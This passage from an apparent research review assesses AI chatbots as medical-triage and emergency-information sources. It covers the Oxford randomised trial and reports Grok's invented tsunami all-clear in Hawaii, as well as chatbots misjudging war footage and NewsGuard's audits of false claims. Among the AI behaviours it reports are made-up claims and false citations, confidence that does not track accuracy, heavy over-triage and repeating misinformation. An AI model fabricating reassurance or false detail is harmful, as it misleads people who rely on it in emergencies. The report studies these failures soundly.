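This is far below 52 per cent, but the two figures measure different things. Here the instructions told the models they were doing psychiatric triage and defined each level, and the emergencies were much more varied. The models were also extremely cautious. Of their 786 mistakes at all levels, 763 rated the case as too urgent, and they correctly rated only 19.6 per cent of the cases that needed an assessment within a week. A chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would never miss an emergency, so a low rate of misses means less when it comes with this much over-triage.

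The models stated high confidence in their answers for all 23 missed emergencies, but they did so in 95.6 per cent of all ratings. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, all 23 would still come out high about a third of the time, so the rating is more useless than misleading. ChatGPT Health's confidence percentages were little better, averaging 79 for correct answers and 76 for wrong ones in the Mount Sinai study. The difference disappeared when Ramaswamy and colleagues compared answers to the same vignette. A user who asks "are you sure?" will therefore learn very little from the number.

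The reasons for the mistakes resemble those in the asthma case. The models often identified that a patient was deteriorating badly or could no longer stay safe, but recommended less urgent care because the patient was not actively suicidal or violent. In both studies, the absence of a well-known danger sign seems to have outweighed the signs that were present. This is the most useful finding the studies share, because developers can write new cases to test for it.

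Newer models were not reliably better on emergencies. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared an older and a newer model in each of four product families. Claude Sonnet and Grok improved, GPT-5 stayed the same and Gemini Pro got slightly worse. Each model was tested on only 28 emergencies, so a single case changes its score by 3.6 percentage points, and none of these differences amounts to more than about two cases.

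Few people in a crisis write messages like the ones in this study, which had a median length of 564 words and contained every fact needed to judge the urgency. Fraile Navarro and colleagues want future tests to include scripted conversations, in which researchers prepare the patient's answers in advance and score the chatbot only after it has had a chance to ask questions. The script would still supply the right fact whenever the chatbot asked for it, but real people forget, misunderstand the question or leave out the symptom that matters. Researchers at Oxford ran a randomised trial to see what happens when they do.

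## The Oxford trial of chatbots against search engines

In the trial, some people used a chatbot to judge a set of symptoms, and others used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, report that the chatbot users chose the right level of care no more often than the others and were worse at working out what might be wrong. The same chatbots nearly always named a relevant condition when the researchers gave them the full description of each illness, so much of what they could have told people did not reach them.

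Random assignment makes the trial stronger evidence than a survey of chatbot users, who may differ from other people in education or health. The researchers also preregistered the trial, recording their design and planned analysis before collecting any data, which left them less room to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. They later added the tests of the chatbots without human participants.

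### Participants and scenarios

Between 21 August and 14 October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific, which Enock and Margetts also used for their survey of trust, and paid them £2.25 each. They randomly divided the participants into four groups, each roughly matching the country's demographic make-up. Three groups each used a chatbot running on a different model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. Participants did not know which model they had and could send as many messages as they liked. The fourth group, the control, could use any source they would ordinarily use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the NHS's.

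Most participants worked through two scenarios, which produced 600 responses per group. A technical fault stopped two of the chatbots from replying for a time, and the researchers had to replace 98 people. Another 101 dropped out partway, but in similar numbers from each group, so this probably did not bias the comparison.

Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and revised them until all three agreed on the right course of action. The conditions were a common cold, hay fever, tinnitus, anaemia, gallstones, a kidney stone, ulcerative colitis, pneumonia, a blood clot in the lung and bleeding around the brain. Each scenario also described the patient's daily life and medical history, including irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what mattered.

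### How the researchers scored the answers

Participants first said which of five options they needed: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, accident and emergency (A&E), or an ambulance. Urgent primary care, for a patient who must see someone soon but does not need a hospital, is roughly the option that Mount Sinai's scale lacked. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the doctors' choice exactly. Choosing A&E when the doctors had chosen an ambulance scored no better than choosing self-care, so the share of wrong answers is larger than the share of dangerous ones.

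Participants then named all the medical conditions they considered relevant to that choice. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, had listed the plausible conditions for each scenario, and the researchers merged their lists. Participants got the mark if they named any condition on the merged list, and wrong guesses were not penalised. The list for the brain haemorrhage also included meningitis and cluster headache, so a participant could name the wrong illness and still get the mark. The score therefore shows whether participants thought of a plausible condition, rather than whether they reached the correct diagnosis.

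### Results

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right disposition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using a chatbot | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | about 43% |

The control group's figures come from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*. On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent.

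The chatbot users did worse than the control group at naming relevant conditions, although the abstract describes them as "no better than the control group" on both measures. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, with a plausible range of 1.45 to 2.13. The control group was also significantly more likely to name one of the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags.

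The groups did not differ significantly on disposition. With 600 responses in each group, the trial could easily have missed a true difference of about five percentage points, so it rules out a large advantage for either group but not a modest one.

In an emergency, the measure that matters most is disposition, the choice of what care to seek. A person who calls an ambulance because they suspect meningitis gets to hospital just as fast if the real problem is a brain haemorrhage. People in the trial who used a chatbot chose what to do about as well as people who searched. Bean and colleagues conclude in their summary that people are better off not using chatbots, but this holds only for understanding what is wrong. Rebecca Payne, the trial's lead doctor, warns in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that asking a chatbot about symptoms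 can be dangerous, a warning that would apply equally to a search engine. Most people in each of the four groups chose the wrong level of care, and all the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the illness was. Users of GPT-4o made very slightly more urgent choices than the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Better conversation could have helped only so much, because the models themselves often got disposition wrong. A participant who got and followed GPT-4o's best advice every time would still have been wrong in more than a third of cases. In The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), Danielle Bitterman of Mass General Brigham suggests a reason, which is that models are trained mostly on textbooks and case reports and much less on the looser judgement that doctors acquire through experience.

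After the trial, the GPT-4o group was more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes, although it had been no better at choosing the right level of care and worse at identifying relevant conditions.

### What went missing in the conversations

The researchers searched every conversation for the conditions that the chatbot had mentioned. A relevant one came up in 65.7 per cent of conversations with GPT-4o, 67 per cent with Llama 3 and 73.2 per cent with Command R+, or about 69 per cent overall. Of the drop from the models' 94.9 per cent, about 26 percentage points came from chatbots never mentioning a relevant condition, and at least another 34 came from participants leaving a mentioned condition out of their final answer.

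The researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message left out information needed to identify the condition, and more symptoms came up later in only seven of those. One participant with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about stomach pain but not where it was or how often it came, and the chatbot suggested indigestion. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which steered the chatbot away from other possible causes. One participant deliberately withheld symptoms to test the chatbot's suggestions against them.

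The chatbots also made mistakes. In two conversations, the chatbot built its answer around a single detail, "Saudi Arabia" in one and "pre-eclampsia" in the other. In two more, it began with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones as the participant supplied further details. One chatbot gave a British participant part of an American phone number and then recommended Triple Zero, the Australian emergency line, a worse version of the fault in Google's answer boxes on first aid. Participants could sometimes correct the errors. Llama 3 at first misread the symptoms of a kidney stone, but the participant redirected the conversation and reached the correct conclusion.

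More of the failures to identify a condition happened after the chatbot had named it than before. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were on the doctors' lists. Participants' final answers contained an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 per cent were on the lists. They would have done nearly as well by choosing from the chatbot's suggestions at random. This is unsurprising, since people who can tell gallstones from indigestion have less need to ask a chatbot. When the researchers asked participants to justify their choices, one said that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

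Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, says in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that people tend to give out information slowly instead of telling the whole story at once. That explains part of the loss, but a participant who described every symptom perfectly still had to choose between a harmless explanation and a serious one. Andrew Bean, the lead author, told the New York Times, in a story The Star reprinted, that the burden should not fall on users and that chatbots should ask follow-up questions as doctors do. Questions would help with missing symptoms, but to help users choose between suggestions, a chatbot would also have to tell them which possibility should decide what they do next.

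The fall from 94.9 to 34.5 per cent probably exaggerates the problem somewhat. The scoring did not penalise wrong guesses, so a long list of conditions was more likely to score than a short one. A language model asked to name every relevant condition will usually produce several, while participants often typed just one. Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg raised a different objection, according to heise online. She argued that people with experience of language models probably wrote the prompts for the models tested "alone", so that result also depended on human skill. The researchers in fact gave the models the scenario text itself, but three doctors had written that text, and it contained every fact the answer required. Neither objection applies to the comparison between the chatbot users and the control group, who read the same scenarios and answered the same questions.

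### Two accounts of the same headache

In the most serious scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a very severe headache while at the cinema with friends. He has a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a form of stroke that causes bleeding into the space around the brain, and needs emergency care.

One participant told GPT-4o about a "terrible headache", a neck too stiff to look down and eyes that hurt in the light. The chatbot suggested a migraine or tension headache. A real patient might have died after following its advice to rest in a dark, quiet room, drink fluids, take ordinary painkillers and see a health professional if the symptoms persisted or got worse.

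Another participant wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", had a stiff neck and trouble concentrating, and could not stand light. They asked what to do. GPT-4o replied that this could be meningitis or a brain haemorrhage and advised going to the emergency room or calling the emergency services.

"Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean told the newspaper. But "suddenly" is an important word to a doctor, because a severe headache that arrives all at once is the classic warning sign of this kind of bleed. The scenario mentioned the sudden onset and the first participant left it out, so this is partly another case of a missing symptom. GPT-4o's first answer was still bad. A severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, and the chatbot had enough information to raise that possibility or at least to ask how quickly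 the pain had started.

It is less clear which words made the difference, because the second message described a worse headache, added a symptom and asked outright what to do. Chatbots can also give different answers to the same message, so a single pair of conversations cannot separate the effect of the wording from chance. Changing one phrase at a time and sending each version many times would isolate the effect of each phrase.

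### Exam questions and simulated patients

Trials with 1,298 people are slow and expensive, so developers would like a cheaper test that detects the same problems. Bean and colleagues tried two. The first used 236 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, on conditions relevant to the scenarios. The models usually scored above the 60 per cent that a human needs to pass, but their scores were only weakly related to how well people did when using them. In several cases a model scored more than 80 per cent on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20 per cent of its users got the matching scenario right.

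For the second test, the researchers replaced the participants with a language model, GPT-4o. They gave it a scenario and told it to act like a patient with no medical knowledge and to write short messages in plain words. GPT-4o consulted one of the three chatbots, then answered the same two questions as the human participants. The researchers ran this ten times for each of the 30 pairings of scenario and chatbot.

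These simulated patients chose the right disposition 57.3 per cent of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, both well above the human participants' rates. They were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 pairings, all ten were right or all ten were wrong about the disposition, whereas real people given the same scenario disagreed. The simulation was also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find difficult. Where simulated patients did ten percentage points better on one scenario than on another, human users of GPT-4o did only about three points better at choosing a disposition, and there was no relationship for naming conditions.

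The most likely explanation is that a model cannot set aside its medical knowledge when a prompt tells it to. Medical writing treats a sudden onset as important, so a model trained on it will tend to mention sudden onset when describing a headache. For the same reason, it will tend to pick the serious possibility out of a list. The human participants failed at both steps. Bean and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their result is a reason for caution about any safety test in which software plays the user, including the simulated calls to emergency dispatchers.

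### Imagined illness, unhurried volunteers

Participants in the trial did not have the illnesses they asked about. Ethan Goh of Stanford University points out in The Star that people may ask about an invented case differently from how they would ask about themselves. Participants could not press on their stomachs to find where it hurt, and they had to guess if the chatbot asked about something the scenario did not mention. But they could copy from a tidy written account of their symptoms, which patients do not have. It isn't clear whether imagining the illness made the task harder or easier.

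The lack of time pressure probably made the chatbots' results better than they would be in an emergency. Participants could send several messages and read the replies at leisure, while a frightened person is likely to type less and skim more. But fear might also lead people to call an ambulance whatever the chatbot wrote, which could reduce the tendency to underestimate urgency. The published averages are also an imprecise measure of performance in emergencies because they combine results for a brain haemorrhage with those for a cold and hay fever.

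Many people in the control group who used a search engine ended up on the NHS website, a free and carefully edited source that most British people already know. People in a country without an equivalent might get worse results from a search. Bean and colleagues note that AI Overviews and similar summaries were still in limited use in 2024. Search has changed since then, so the choice between a chatbot and a search engine is now less clear-cut.

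Some participants in the chatbot groups also relied on search, and a few in the control group used a chatbot. The researchers analysed everyone by assigned group, which preserves the randomisation but tends to make the tools look more alike than they are.

Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026), in *Symptom checkers*, argue that studies based on written cases are not enough to judge tools of this kind. They want researchers to recruit people in advance and have them record their symptoms and the care they use whenever they fall ill at home. This would answer the objection about imagined illness, but the study would need a very large group to catch even a few brain haemorrhages. Researchers would also have to intervene if a chatbot told one of those patients to lie down in the dark.

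### Other comparisons

Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, ran a randomised trial that removed one possible cause of the Oxford results, participants leaving out symptoms. They gave 600 people in Germany cases based on what real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care, saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-assessment app, and then chose again. The researchers had entered the full cases themselves.

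ChatGPT's advice still made no difference: 54.8 per cent of choices were correct before people read it and 54.2 per cent after. Accuracy in the Ada group rose from 53.2 to 64.5 per cent. Complete information was evidently not enough to make ChatGPT useful, though the trial cannot show how far its advice was wrong and how far people failed to take it in. Ada's success shows that software can improve these decisions, at least when researchers pick one of the best apps and fill in the forms. Cheng (2026), on the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues in which patients with real complaints used an AI symptom-assessment platform. The patients became less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. Neither study included a search engine.

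The evidence that favours chatbots over search comes mainly from tests without members of the public. *Evaluating search engines and large language models for answering health questions* (2025) put 150 health questions to four search engines and seven language models. The models answered about 80 per cent correctly, compared with 50 to 70 per cent for the search engines, which often returned pages that did not address the question. This advantage fits the Oxford finding that the models contain the knowledge, but the test measured only what the tools returned, and the Oxford participants lost half of what their chatbots returned.

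People with some training may lose less. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students in which those with a language model made the correct diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without one. The students presumably knew which findings to report and which suggestions to discard. But Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model did only marginally better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone.

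### Newer models

All three models in the Oxford trial date from 2024, and OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o. A company spokesperson told the New York Times that its newer models make far fewer errors in potentially urgent situations and are roughly six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. Asking more questions should bring out some of the symptoms that users leave out. But if the original rate was very low, the new one could still be low, and the comparison does not show whether the chatbot asks the right question, such as how quickly a headache began.

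Independent testing of ChatGPT up to early 2026 was less encouraging. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) tested 22 versions on 45 written cases, ten times each. The best, o1-mini, was right 74 per cent of the time, and newer versions were not better overall. However, the reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had improved at recognising cases that people could treat themselves. Models OpenAI released later in 2026 may well have broken this pattern. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but consider it unclear whether the people using them will do better too. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Oxford trial with models from 2026.

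A much larger trial in China has compared search engines with newer models than those in the Oxford trial. According to a registry entry reproduced in Syfrah (2025), researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology enrolled 6,360 people between April and July 2025. Each participant read one of 48 cases, guessed the illness and the care it needed, and answered again after using either DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, or a search engine. Twelve of the cases call for immediate care, so the trial could produce a separate result for emergencies, which Oxford's averages do not provide. The entry, last updated in November 2025, gives no results. Under its criteria, the researchers would exclude search users who finished in under three minutes and chatbot users who finished in under six. These limits are meant to remove careless answers, but they also remove the hurried users who most resemble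 people in an emergency, and more of them from the chatbot group.

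## Wrong answers during the 2025 Pacific tsunami and the Israel–Iran war

The correct answer to a question about a tsunami or a war can change within minutes, unlike the advice for a sudden, severe headache, which rarely changes. In the summer of 2025, many people asked about the Pacific tsunami and the Israel–Iran war using Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. Anyone can tag Grok in a reply to a post, and it answers publicly. Similar mistakes in private conversations with ChatGPT or Gemini would probably have gone unnoticed, so Grok's prominence in these cases does not mean that other chatbots did better.

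### A false all-clear in Hawaii

On 29 July 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula. The National Weather Service puts the time at 23:24:56 UTC, or 1.25 pm in Hawaii. At 2.43 pm the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Honolulu issued a warning for the whole state. The center forecast waves of 3 to 10 feet (roughly 1 to 3 metres) in exposed harbours facing north and northwest, according to Businger (2025), a professor of atmospheric sciences at the University of Hawaiʻi.

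According to *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information*, a report by the San Francisco news site SFGATE reprinted in The Star, Grok wrote that evening that the centre had cancelled the warning at 3.23 pm because data showed no significant waves, and added: "No impacts occurred – Hawaii is safe." Grok repeated the false cancellation to other users and cited sources for it incorrectly. Yet four minutes after the 3.23 pm claim, it correctly told another user that evacuations were under way and that warnings were active for Hawaii and parts of Alaska.

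| Hawaii time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1.25 pm | Earthquake off Kamchatka |
| 2.43 pm | Tsunami warning for all of Hawaii |
| 3.23 pm | Time of the cancellation that Grok invented |
| 5–6 pm | Heavy traffic away from the coast in Honolulu |
| About 7.30 pm | Earliest likely arrival of the waves (estimate) |
| Evening, exact times not reported | Grok's false answer and, four minutes later, its correct one |
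| After 10.30 pm | The centre downgrades the warning to an advisory |
| 30 July | Officials cancel the advisory |

The estimate in the table assumes that a tsunami crosses the deep Pacific at about 800 kilometres an hour. The epicentre was about 5,000 kilometres from Honolulu, so the waves needed a little over six hours to get there. At 3.23 pm they had covered about a third of the distance. Instruments in the open ocean might have measured small waves by then, but nobody could have known that Hawaii had escaped.

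Grok's answer was falsely reassuring. During Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018, checking social media had helped some people learn sooner that the alert was false. In 2025, doing the same could give people there a false all-clear attributed to the centre that had issued the tsunami warning.

X did not respond to SFGATE's questions, and the origin of the false cancellation is unknown. Grok may have drawn on a cancellation notice from an earlier tsunami, since most warnings end with one, or on a user's post about another coast. It may have generated the claim without any source. When one user complained, Grok replied, "We'll improve accuracy."

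### The complaint about Google

Social media users also complained that Google's AI Overviews gave inaccurate information about the warnings in Hawaii and elsewhere. One critic called an AI Overview "dangerously wrong", but had made it appear by adding "+ai" to the search. The example shows that Google's system could produce a wrong answer about an active tsunami warning, but people who typed an ordinary search may not have been shown an AI summary at all.

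Google had said in a document published in May that it sets an even higher bar for reliable sources on high-stakes queries. Its spokesperson told SFGATE that Search updates quickly as new pages appear and that it now displayed a dedicated alert. When the reporter searched for "tsunami" the next morning, a small advisory symbol appeared, followed by ordinary news stories once officials had cancelled the advisory for the San Francisco Bay Area. Such an alert is safer than a generated summary because it can repeat the official status without rewriting it, but the reporter searched too late to see what Google displayed while the waves were crossing the ocean.

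### What harm is documented

No large tsunami reached Hawaii, and there was no major damage. The Hawaiʻi Emergency Management Agency's *All Clear* (2025) announced the end of the threat on 30 July. No documented case links an injury or death to Grok's answers, and there is no count of the people who read them or stayed near the shore because of them.

The documented problems with the evacuation were traffic, communication and coordination. News From The States describes standstill traffic on Oahu, with drivers afraid they would not get out in time. Almost a year later, Honolulu's emergency department published a review whose main lessons included explaining more clearly how to evacuate and coordinating better internally. The traffic is evidence that a great many people did leave, so Grok's mistake clearly did not stop the evacuation, though it could still have kept some people at home.

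Hawaii also had more time than many places get. Someone who believed Grok in the late afternoon had hours to hear a siren, get another phone alert or notice the neighbours leaving. After an earthquake just offshore, the first wave can arrive within minutes, and a person given a false all-clear might hear nothing further before it does.

Fake videos also circulated alongside the false answers. Beaty (2025), in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications*, describes AI-generated clips of giant waves, some made to look as if they were filmed through an aeroplane window, that drew millions of views before moderators and fact-checkers could respond. The videos exaggerated the danger while Grok denied it, so someone scrolling through X could see both errors within a minute.

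### Grok in the war of June 2025

Israel and Iran went to war six weeks before the tsunami. People far away wanted to know which reports were true, while people in Tel Aviv and Tehran had more practical questions, such as whether a missile had hit the airport.

NPR (2025) reported that chatbot companies had not shared data on how often people asked about current events. Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* used X's data to show that users called on Grok 2.3 million times between 5 and 12 June, just before the war. Some were joking, but of 434 replies that tagged Grok under one widely discussed post that month, nearly 68 per cent asked whether the photographs were authentic or asked for background on the troops in them.

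DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) is the most detailed account of what Grok told people. DFRLab, the Digital Forensic Research Lab, studies disinformation at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Its researchers used a monitoring service to collect Grok's posts in English, Arabic and Spanish from 12 to 15 June, about 450,000 in all. A language model, GPT-4.1, identified nearly 130,000 as concerning the conflict, directly or indirectly. Nearly half of these dealt with misinformation and verification. More than 80 per cent of all the collected posts were in English, so many of the people asking were probably following the war from abroad.

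The researchers read Grok's replies about a few viral posts and accounts rather than checking 130,000 answers for accuracy, so the study is good evidence of how Grok failed but gives no overall error rate.

The main example is an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, presented as Ben Gurion Airport in Tel Aviv, which got more than 6.8 million views. The man who posted it challenged others to check it with Grok, but when he asked Grok himself, it contradicted him. Users then tagged Grok 353 times under the post, and it replied 312 times, sometimes confirming and denying the damage within the same minute. Some replies attributed the damage to a real missile attack by Yemen's Houthi movement on 4 May. Others placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran and cited text that was not in the video, where the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

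X lets volunteers attach corrections, called community notes, to misleading posts. Before this video had a note, 31 per cent of Grok's replies said that it showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport, and another 3 per cent accepted the damage as real but named a different airport. Grok began to cite the note within about a minute of its first known appearance, and cited it 67 times to explain that the video was not authentic. A few later replies still called the footage real.

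Asking again would have exposed some of these mistakes. If each reply before the note had an independent 31 per cent chance of wrongly confirming the Tel Aviv damage, two replies would have disagreed about 43 per cent of the time and both would have been wrong about 10 per cent of the time. A person who asked twice could often have found that Grok was unreliable on this question, but not which answer was right. The replies were probably not fully independent, since many users asked similar questions at about the same time.

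Grok also contradicted itself about whether an account named Daily Iran Military was the official account of Iran's military, saying in one post that it was and in another that it wasn't. The account had a blue tick, which X once gave to verified accounts and now sells to subscribers. People who want to follow evacuation instructions need to know which accounts belong to the authorities, so this mistake could do more damage than misjudging a video.

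Grok handled another rumour well. A post with more than four million views claimed that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. In the more than 170 replies the researchers examined, Grok consistently answered that it could not verify the claim. So it could acknowledge a lack of evidence, at least for a written claim with no dramatic footage attached.

Similar mistakes occurred in 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. X had its busiest day ever on 2 March, according to RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*, and paid users according to the attention their posts attracted, which rewarded fake war footage. In one example from Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it*, Grok identified a video of an earlier Israeli strike on Gaza as recent footage from Tehran. The work of Factnameh,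 which checks claims in Persian, sometimes improved Grok's answers. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) describes accurate replies in which Grok cited Factnameh and other professional fact-checkers.

### Full Fact's tests of war images

From February 2026, reporters at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking. They put it to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models just before the fact check was published and again afterwards. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of answers, so an error rate can't be calculated from these figures.

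Many of the errors concerned British politics, but several involved the war or were relevant to it.

| What the material was | What the models answered | Models that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A 2022 fire in Saudi Arabia | A fire in Tel Aviv | Grok |
| A fire near Glasgow Central Station | A missile attack on Tel Aviv, or footage from October 2024 | Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| A fake image of an Iranian children's funeral | A real photograph | Grok, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
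| A fake image of a human chain around an Iranian power plant | A real photograph | Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| A video game clip of a jet being shot down | Israel's missile defences | ChatGPT |
| A real market fire in the United Arab Emirates in 2020 | An AI-generated video | Gemini 3.1 Pro |

The last row differs from the others because the mistake was to call real footage fake. As fake footage becomes more common, people will reasonably suspect real footage too, and a chatbot that wrongly says a video of a real fire is AI-generated could persuade someone nearby to ignore the fire.

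ChatGPT's answer about Glasgow also gave convincing but false details, naming an Israeli news outlet, a date and a street in Tel Aviv where the building had supposedly burned. A reader would normally take that much detail as a sign that somebody had traced the video.

OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used an interface for software developers instead of the ordinary ChatGPT product, and that the prompts contained links to social media posts, not the images or videos themselves. The second objection matters because a model that receives only a link may be unable to inspect the picture. In that case, its mistakes show that it will answer without seeing the picture, but they show little about how well it recognises fakes. Many people also paste links, so the test is less artificial than OpenAI's objection suggests.

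Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. Google ran those tests after Full Fact had contacted it, when Full Fact's corrections were already online, so they can't show what the website would have answered on the day. The models' age is a fair objection to the results for Gemini 2.5, but less so for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was wrong in seven of the 33 cases recorded before publication. Grok was wrong in 23 of them. X did not respond.

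### Stale and conflicting sources

After Full Fact published its corrections, all the models that had been wrong about a fake photograph from a damaged Ryanair plane changed their answers, and Grok corrected several other answers by citing Full Fact. This and the community note under the airport video suggest that a good source can improve an answer almost at once, but such a source may not exist in the first hours of an emergency. Al Jazeera cites a Bloomberg analysis in which half of community notes took up to about 14 hours to appear in early 2025, more than twice the time the tsunami took to reach Hawaii.

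Accurate reports can also mislead a chatbot. DFRLab describes an AI-generated video of collapsing buildings in Tel Aviv that Grok judged real based on reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. The outlets had correctly reported that Iran struck the city, which made such footage plausible, but their reports were not about this video.

Reputable sources can be wrong too. Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, trace a story that a Chinese cargo plane had secretly flown military aid to Iran. It began with a screenshot from a flight-tracking site, and Britain's Telegraph and Australia's News.com.au reported versions of it. The tracking site and the airline both denied that any of the airline's planes had entered Iranian airspace. Six days after the claim appeared, Talbot and Olson asked 11 chatbots about it, and six repeated it as fact. Limiting the chatbots to established publishers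 would not have prevented this. A journalist could have called the airline, but a chatbot relies on someone else having done so and published the answer.

This problem is easier to solve for a tsunami warning, because one official body decides whether the warning is in force. A chatbot can read that body's current messages instead of weighing news reports against posts on X. Grok's two answers in Hawaii suggest that it had access to accurate information but did not use it consistently.

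### Why two people get different answers

A language model usually picks each fragment of text partly at random from the likely ones, to avoid repetitive prose. If "yes" and "no" are both fairly likely, some users will get one and some the other. The rest of the reply then tends to support whichever word came first. When a chatbot searches before it answers, it may also find different pages for different users, especially while people are posting every few seconds.

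NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, lists further reasons in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, including the user's location, language, subscription and earlier conversation. Providers also change their systems without notice, so a test that goes well may go badly a few days later.

The wording of a question also affects the answer. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports on a study of six commercial chatbots' answers about emerging news. Their accuracy varied considerably between regions of the world. They also handled imperfect prompts very poorly, and someone in a car asking about an evacuation is unlikely to write a perfect one.

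This variation makes errors hard to find. A provider that tests one tsunami question once may get the correct answer and conclude that its system is reliable. Measuring the risk requires checking many answers against the official alerts in force at the time.

### Answering instead of declining

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots declined 31 per cent of its test prompts about the news in August 2024 and none in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of answers that repeated a false claim rose from 18 to 35 per cent. NewsGuard attributes both changes to live web search, which let chatbots answer more questions but exposed them to unreliable pages and propaganda.

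The share of answers that correctly rejected the false claim also rose, however, from 51 to 65 per cent. NewsGuard (2025) acknowledges in its press release that the failure rate fell from 49 to 35 per cent if refusals count as failures. Including the June and July audits, which covered 11 chatbots, also shows how much the results vary from month to month.

| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Declined | Rejected the claim |
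|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28.5% | 11.5% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The false-answer rate in NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) was barely higher than a year earlier. It rose by 15 percentage points over the next month, probably more because of the choice of claims than because of any change in the chatbots. The fall in refusals is more convincing than the near-doubling of false answers because it is steadier.

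Whether the trade was worthwhile depends on what people lose by a wrong answer. Suppose a correct answer benefits the user by *b* compared with a refusal, and a false one costs the user *h*. Between the two Augusts, correct answers rose by 14 percentage points and false ones by 17, so the average change per question was

0.14*b* − 0.17*h*.

This is positive only if *b* is more than about 1.2 times *h*, which might be true for an idle question about politics. But someone on a beach who asks whether a tsunami warning is still active could die because of a false "no", and a correct "yes" adds little to the alert already on their phone. A refusal with a link to the warning centre is therefore much better for them than an answer that is right two times out of three.

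NewsGuard's rates should not be used as the error rate in an emergency, because the headline figure combines results from three kinds of prompt. For each false claim, NewsGuard uses a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt from someone who wants help spreading it. NewsGuard says this mix reflects how people really use chatbots. People do ask leading questions in emergencies ("Why did they cancel the warning?"), but the malicious prompts do not represent a frightened parent looking for safety information. NewsGuard also tests only claims it already knows to be false, and it has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells data for making chatbots more reliable.

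Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* and The Decoder published August 2025 results for each chatbot, which varied widely. Claude repeated false claims in 10 per cent of its answers, Gemini in 17 per cent, ChatGPT in 40 per cent and Pi, a chatbot from Inflection, in 57 per cent. Perplexity, which had rejected every false claim a year earlier, repeated them in 47 per cent of its answers. None of the companies responded to NewsGuard.

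### More recent results

In a January 2026 audit that used ten claims, 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28 per cent of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). That rate is close to the one for June 2025, so the results show no clear improvement over the half-year. NewsGuard tested the same 11 products again in May 2026, in its latest audit, but did not give a rate in its public summary.

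Chatbots did better in a test without malicious prompts. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard wrote one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran. In mid-July they asked six chatbots with web access all 30 questions. The chatbots clearly debunked the story about three-quarters of the time. They failed to challenge it at all in 12 of 180 answers (7 per cent), while the first page of search results failed in 18 of 120 cases (15 per cent), according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

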